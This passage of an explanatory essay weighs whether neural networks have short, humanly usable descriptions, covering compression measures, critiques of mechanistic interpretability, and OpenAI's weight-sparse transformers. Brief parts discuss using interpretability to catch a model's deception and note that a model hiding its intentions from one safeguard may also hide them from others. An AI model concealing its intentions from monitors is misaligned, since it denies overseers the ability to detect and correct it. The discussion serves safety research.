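Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of cells that repeatedly changes according to a simple rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. With little computing power, networks did best by learning about larger patterns that move along the row and collide, which takes a long program. Above a certain level, a network that worked through the changes one step at a time did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. The shortest usable description of the same data was therefore longer for a network with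 less computing power. The researchers expect such a fall to be unusual with natural data, where more computing power normally reveals more structure.

Their measurements also weaken the argument from a complicated world. In samples of web text, chess games and small images, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values, which a network can do well without storing. Data can therefore be almost impossible to compress even if what a network learns from them is fairly compact. Text had the highest epiplexity of the three, so Lillicrap and Kording's argument may be stronger for language models than for image classifiers.

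### How many bits a network learns

*Prequential coding* describes a network through its training more efficiently. Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied it to image classifiers in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. Alice and Bob both have the images and the training code, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first few labels, and both train identical networks on them. She then uses the network's predictions to encode the next labels in fewer bits, and both train again. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice without receiving any weights.

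Suppose the first 100 of 1,000 labels take 3 bits each to encode and the rest take 0.5, for a total of 750 bits. If the final network could encode all of them at 0.1 bits each, the total would be 100 bits. The difference of 650 bits is called the *regret*, and people have long informally treated it as the number of bits that describe the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the regret is on average at least the number of bits needed to pick out the trained weights from those the same procedure could have produced with other labels.

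Prequential coding still has to transmit the exact training data, including their random details. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing a network, the student, that trains on text it generates itself. A stronger network, the teacher, chooses which pieces of that text the student trains on, and the code records only these choices. If the student assigns eight words equal probability and the teacher assigns all its probability to one of them, recording the choice takes about 3 bits. If the teacher also assigns all eight equal probability, recording the choice takes almost no bits, because any of them will do. The length of the code is roughly the disagreement between the two networks' predictions, summed over training.

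Qiu and colleagues report a description length of about one bit per weight for language models whose size and amount of training data make the best use of a given computing budget. Good quantisation methods use up to four bits per weight. The researchers also found that among models that predict text equally well, larger ones compress to smaller sizes, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

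At one bit per weight, a model with a billion weights still takes 125 megabytes, far more than anyone could hold in mind. That doesn't prove Lillicrap and Kording right, because a shorter description might exist. But the code doesn't help people understand the model, because it is a list of choices among samples, and using it requires repeating the student's training. It also describes the student, which may compute its answers differently from the teacher.

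### Doubts about the mechanistic programme

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that people should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability. They argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can work with has to be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If such an explanation existed, it might be possible to make the model vastly simpler and more efficient.

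Engineers would gladly replace a language model with a paragraph of code, but they haven't found one that works. This is a good argument against short descriptions that cover everything a model does and are also quick to use. It doesn't rule out a short description that is slow to use, such as AlphaZero's training recipe, or one that covers only part of what the model does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that partial descriptions leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks are. A rule that correctly describes a model's response to 99.9% of requests will be wrong about 1,000 requests in every million. They also point to the field's record. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that seemed to perform one task, but the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

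They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracking every molecule. This means finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them, much as in steering. They think developers can make models safer this way without understanding the mechanism.

Nanda, who had led the work on the network that adds mod 113, also became less optimistic. In an interview recorded in July 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". Nanda himself was more moderate. He said people shouldn't expect interpretability, or any other safety research, to make them confident that a model isn't deceptive, but that a moderately reliable way to find deception would be extremely helpful. He compared the field to biology, which is very useful even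 though organisms may be too complex to understand completely.

Wiblin's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safeguards. If that means catching 81% of dangerous thoughts, and a second safeguard independently catches 80%, together they miss about 4%. But the misses may not be independent, because a model that hides its intentions from one safeguard may hide them from the other too. Wiblin also worried that the deception could be in the part nobody understands.

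### Descriptions that answer one question

Lillicrap and Kording require that a compact description be able to do what the network does. People who want to understand a network often need much less. Someone who wants to know how a model chooses the quotation mark that ends a string of text doesn't need to know what the model has learned about balloons. Wilkenfeld's definition allows for this, since the context determines which information a person must be able to generate.

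Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model of how the brain controls eye movements might be useful, and that physicists can predict a gas's behaviour from its temperature and pressure without following every atom. They doubt that this approach extends to complicated abilities, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. This is a good reason to doubt that a few numbers could summarise everything a network does, but a weaker reason to doubt that its separate abilities have short descriptions.

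A partial description is risky when nobody knows where it stops being accurate. Nanda gives an example from the fact-editing method ROME. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model gives directions to the tower by way of Rome, which suggests that the edit has replaced one record with another. But if a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may also answer "Rome". According to Nanda, the edit adds a very strong new signal and leaves the old fact in place. The short description, that one record replaced another, predicts the model's answers about travel but not its answer about Obama.

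Another reply is that the description doesn't have to fit in a human mind. Lillicrap and Kording mention that a superhuman AI might understand a network that people can't. On the compression account, the AI would then understand the network, but a person who only asked it questions would not.

### Training networks to be easier to describe

Researchers can also change the networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

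The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

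The team then spent about a day of one researcher's time explaining each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. (A channel here is one number in the list that an attention head or the residual stream carries.)

| Task | Main parts of the explanation | Connections between those parts and the network |
|---|---|---|
| End a string with the matching quotation mark | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
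| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts the main explanation leaves out |

The explanation for quotation marks uses only nine of the 41 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

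The short explanation for lists also helped researchers predict new behaviour. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this mistake, and they did, even in the complete model. Long lists also caused it in dense models of similar ability.

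Sparsity shortens the part of a network's description that a person has to examine to answer a particular question, but it doesn't necessarily make the whole description short. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, in addition to the bits for its value. A sparse model with ten million nonzero weights therefore takes more bits to store than a dense model with ten million weights.

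*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, a much larger fraction than in dense models. That would let researchers start from the weights instead of first choosing a task, but a person would still have to go through a very large number of explanations.

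The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Making a model sparser makes it less capable, but making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both ability and interpretability.

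To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the sparse and dense models. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest doing the same for a frontier model on a narrow range of inputs, such as those relevant to deception, because covering everything the model does would take far too many resources.

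The paper acknowledges that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The three circuits it explains can't show whether this is true, because a programmer could solve their tasks in a few lines of code.
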